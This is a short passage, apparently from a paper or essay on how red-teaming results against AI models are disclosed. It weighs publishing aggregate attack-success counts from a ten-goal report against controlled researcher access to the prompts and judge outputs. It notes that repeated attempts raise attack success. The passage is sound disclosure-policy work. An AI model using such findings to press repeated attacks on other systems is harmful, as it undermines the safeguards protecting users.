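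However, no row in the ten-goal report requires such labels. The counts 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1 show how successes are spread without identifying the goals or prompts. Attackers could learn from the curve that persistence helps, but they could also learn this by trying. Researchers who need the prompts and responses, for instance to check the judge, could get them under controlled access, as Kaur proposes for test sets held by independent bodies. The public would still be unable to check whether the goals were realistic or the successes harmful.
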